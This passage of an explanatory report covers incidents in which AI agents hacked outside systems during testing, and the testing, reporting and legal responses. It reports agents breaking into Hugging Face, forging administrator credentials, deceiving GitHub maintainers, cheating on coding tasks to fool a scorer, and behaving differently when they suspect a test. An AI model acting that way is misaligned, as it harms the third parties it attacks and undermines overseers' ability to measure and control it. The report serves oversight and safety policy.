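A high level of suspicion leaves the rate that matters almost unconstrained. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *r*₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *r*₂ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

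*m* = *ar*₁ + (1 − *a*)*r*₂

The same measured rate can fit very different values of *r*₂. Suppose a test has a measured rate of 3.1% and the model suspects it is being tested in 96% of runs. (These figures come from two different tests of Mythos 5.2, so the combination is only an illustration.) If suspicion makes no difference, *r*₂ is 3.1%. If the model never misbehaves when suspicious, every case must come from the other 4% of runs, and *r*₂ is about 78%. If it misbehaves only when suspicious, *r*₂ is zero.

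Separately reading the runs in which the model never mentions suspecting a test would help, but there may be too few, and in some the model may have suspected a test without saying so. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can instead weaken the signals associated with being tested and rerun the same scenarios, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access too, because without it they may soon be unable to verify claims about a model's safety.

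## What has been changed, who must report, and who is liable

OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they test agents without waiting for reliable estimates of how often agents misbehave. The evidence for the changes varies, and several of them make tests less realistic. Reporting laws written before the summer of 2026 mostly do not cover incidents of this kind, and it is still unclear who is liable when an agent breaks into a system that nobody asked it to access.

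### Limits stated as instructions

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in each prompt. Testers should phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which still apply if the sandbox fails. A false claim that there is no internet access gives the agent a reason to think anything it reaches is simulated.

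The new wording is easy to add, but Anthropic cites no test comparing it with the old wording. The closest evidence comes from re-enactments of the PyPI attack in which Mythos 5 was reminded of the scope. Anthropic found that a single further turn cut the reminder's success rate from 90% to 55%. A limit stated once, at the start of a run of a thousand actions, could therefore lose much of its force. But the reminder came after the attack had begun, and a rule in the opening prompt might have kept the model from starting.

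Outside tests, people rarely write down limits. A customer who wants a gym class, for example, will not list the systems that the agent must leave alone. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's October report, notes that Anthropic thinks clearer prompts might have prevented some of the failures. It adds that because users set ambiguous tasks every day, Anthropic combines clear limits with alignment training and classifiers (programs that detect and block prohibited actions).

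### Solvable tasks and a way to stop

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that a challenge can be solved in principle before they set it. The concentration of unsolved tasks on the Hugging Face agents' message board supports this precaution, although the evidence is only correlational.

For the hardest tests, checking that a task is possible may be as hard as doing it. ExploitGym reports that some of its tasks may be impossible, but the only sure way to show that a flaw can be exploited is to exploit it. OpenAI could have dropped the 198 tasks that none of its models had solved. The test would then have contained only tasks that earlier models had solved, so it could no longer have shown that a new model could do something its predecessors could not.

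A task can also become impossible after it starts, as happened when the research model's target shut down after 24 hours. Giving the model a usable way to stop addresses this. The evidence comes from experiments, in which this option sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating on contradictory coding tasks and led Anthropic's research model to give up instead of attacking outsiders. OpenAI is extending the idea to training, with graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

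The drawback is that an agent may stop too early. If an agent can solve 60% of its tasks but abandons one in ten of those, it will score 54%. In a test of dangerous hacking skills, that lower score would understate the danger. Anthropic had a similar worry about laziness when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release.

### The public product's harness

The largest effect is the more than hundredfold drop in compromised infrastructure that OpenAI measured when it used the public product's harness and standing instructions. This result is tentative. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also writes that the tendency "can drop" this far, which suggests a best case.

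OpenAI gives the ratio but not the starting rate or the number of runs, which are needed to judge it. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for clean runs, showing that a rate of 6% had fallen below 0.06% would take about 5,000 runs without an incident. The experiment also changed both the model's instructions and the software around it. The Codex instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, so much of the improvement may come from them and little from the software.

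Public products have further safeguards that the tests left out. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that those in one of its coding products would have blocked two. OpenAI found that, in each run it checked, a second model that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

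But a tester who adds all of this is measuring the product, while many security tests are meant to find the most the underlying model can do. Those tests need reduced safeguards and a sealed environment. Tests of how an agent behaves for customers need the public harness, so it makes sense to run the two kinds of test separately.

### No live internet

In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures work. An agent with no route to an outside system cannot attack one, but it is difficult to make sure that no route exists. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but their package server did, and OpenAI has since removed that server from the sandboxes. Anthropic's guidance for testers allows only one outside connection, to the model itself. It also asks testers to have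 the model try to escape, under close supervision, before an evaluation begins.

Testing without internet access is less realistic. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a source saying that Irregular's sandboxes had internet access to give a realistic picture of what the models could do, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. AISI allowed access so its agents could download tools. An offline copy of the web is good enough for practising with forms, but it has artificial gaps, and a model that detects them may infer that it is being tested and behave differently.

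Both developers have also strengthened isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's staff must now pause an activity that triggers the most severe alerts if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. These changes disrupted training at OpenAI, which paused reinforcement learning on its latest models and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August.

### Who noticed, and when

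Most of the delay in these cases came before anyone responsible knew what had happened.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time until the developer knew | Time from then until it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | 9 days | less than a day |
| Attacks by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | Anthropic | roughly three to four months for the earliest | 3 days, for the two organisations it could reach |
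| Attack by an early Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | six to eight months | by 9 September |
| False homicide tip | Anthropic | within 81 days | the rest of the 81 days |

Anthropic began its July review on a Thursday, found the three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations the following Monday. Neither of the two it reached had detected anything. Hugging Face did detect its intruder, but it had an automated system for sorting security alerts, and the intruder was unusually active, which made it much harder to miss than a single agent using a weak password.

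Sometimes a third party discloses an incident before the developer or the victim does. On 4 September, a group called Nightingale Collective revealed the roughly 18,000 agent messages it had found on DSEwiki, a little-known public German wiki. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

In the earliest of Anthropic's July cases, notifying the victims took about 3% of the total time. A legal deadline for reporting after discovery would have shortened only that part.

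### Duties to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
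- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last kind does not count if it happens in a test reasonably designed to elicit that behaviour.

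None of the incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, and none came close to $1 billion in damage, so only the last kind could apply. Mythos 5 deceived the maintainers of a GitHub project, not its own developer. OpenAI's agents come closest to meeting the definition. They forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's own systems, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit exploits against its own targets, not the takeover of a research cluster. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and that their reasoning rarely involved deceiving people. The law keeps these reports out of public records, so outsiders may never learn how a developer interpreted the definition.

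New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of these cases. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If New York's regulators define "critical safety incident" as California does, a similar break-in next year would raise the same doubts, and the reporting deadline would be shorter.

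The European Union's AI Act covers more, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", including serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and the Hugging Face break-in plausibly qualifies. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which may cover OpenAI's internal model and Anthropic's pre-release exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but it powered only about one in twenty of the agents.

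Data-breach laws place the main duty on whoever held the data. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a company usually has 72 hours to tell the authorities after it learns of a personal data breach. The company whose users' email addresses Opus 4.7 downloaded had not noticed the breach, so it could not have reported it.

Much of what the public knows therefore comes from disclosures that no law clearly required. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically.

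A lower legal threshold for reporting would catch more cases, but it could also overwhelm regulators. If a model circumvented a restriction in 0.01% of its responses and produced 100 million responses a day (a hypothetical number), its developer would have to report 10,000 cases daily. Unauthorised access to an outsider's system would be a more practical trigger, since Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found only seven runs with a severe break-in.

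### Intent and knowledge

Laws against hacking were written for people who act knowingly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires intent, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, says the law on AI-enabled hacking is still unclear and that, to commit an offence, "you knowingly hack a website".

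OpenAI's staff did not learn that agents had been inside Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out. In late June they knew that agents were misusing the package server, but that server was OpenAI's own. Some agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised. The same statement from an employee would be damning evidence against the company, but a court that treats an agent as a tool, as the appeals court did in Amazon's case against Perplexity, has no obvious way to attribute an agent's knowledge to the company. That ruling would also make it harder for OpenAI to blame somebody else, because OpenAI both made and used these agents.

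The gym customer is in a similar position. He gave the agent its task but did not know it would cancel another member's reservation until it had done so.

### Negligence

A victim who cannot prove intent can try to show negligence, meaning that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a loss. US courts sometimes use a formula from the judge Learned Hand to decide what was reasonable. If *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, leaving the precaution out is negligent when

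*B* < *PL*

With many runs, the expected number of incidents can replace *P*. At the rate in Anthropic's July review, 100,000 security runs would produce about four break-ins. If each cost the victim $250,000 (a hypothetical figure), the expected loss would be about $1 million. Checking that a sandbox has no internet connection costs far less than that.

The main dispute would probably be whether the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI could say that nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack before. A claimant would point to the message board that one team noticed in May and the alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff let the test continue. Any developer whose agents do the same thing now has a weaker defence than OpenAI. The remedies that OpenAI and Anthropic have published could also become a benchmark of reasonable care for judging companies that ignore them.

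Hugging Face could also struggle to recover damages for negligence, because US courts often refuse to award them for purely financial harm, with no injury or property damage, unless the parties had a special relationship. Hugging Face's main costs were probably staff time and repairs. The CFAA allows some civil claims, but not for negligently designed software. Because OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, the terms of service might support a contract claim, the kind of claim Amazon is now pursuing against Perplexity.

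Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences and to release the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. These were the company's first public demands, and neither depended on any of the theories above.

### The attorneys general

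In a letter dated 3 August, within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts told Sam Altman that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop all evaluations that prompt models to pursue advanced exploits until it can show that it controls them. Stopping these evaluations would remove one source of danger, but it would not make the models less capable, and OpenAI would know less about what they can do.

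Alabama went further on 24 August. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), its attorney general, Steve Marshall, accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The subpoena, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), contains 16 requests. They cover every unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model and documents that would establish all the damage anyone suffered from the July break-in. A negligence claim would also need evidence of that damage.

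One request is for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. This could lead investigators to the people who saw the warning signs, but it could also make employees more reluctant to speak up, even though Alabama and the other states had demanded whistleblower protection three weeks earlier.

The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama's subpoena cites only one state consumer-protection provision and no federal, privacy or data-breach law. Under that provision, Alabama would not have to prove that OpenAI meant to hack anyone. But it would presumably have to identify something deceptive or unfair in how OpenAI did business, such as a misleading statement about safety, because Hugging Face was the victim of an intrusion rather than a misled consumer.

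The subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that OpenAI broke any law. OpenAI responded that it was conducting a review with external advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI published the report two days later.

### Access for outside evaluators

While officials were demanding documents, developers were agreeing to let in more outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

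OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Even a few redactions can remove much of the most useful evidence from a report. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed this in its November report, so readers at least know that the evidence exists.

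METR says that a full investigation of an incident would require investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without part of its data, to test whether that part caused the problem. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had much less access, especially to the internal model and its training.

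An AI developer can choose whom to admit, unlike a bank, whose examiners have legal powers. In September, the British MP Liam Byrne responded to reports that Anthropic had not given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. He argued that Britain could not lead on AI security if its institute could not test the most advanced models in advance.
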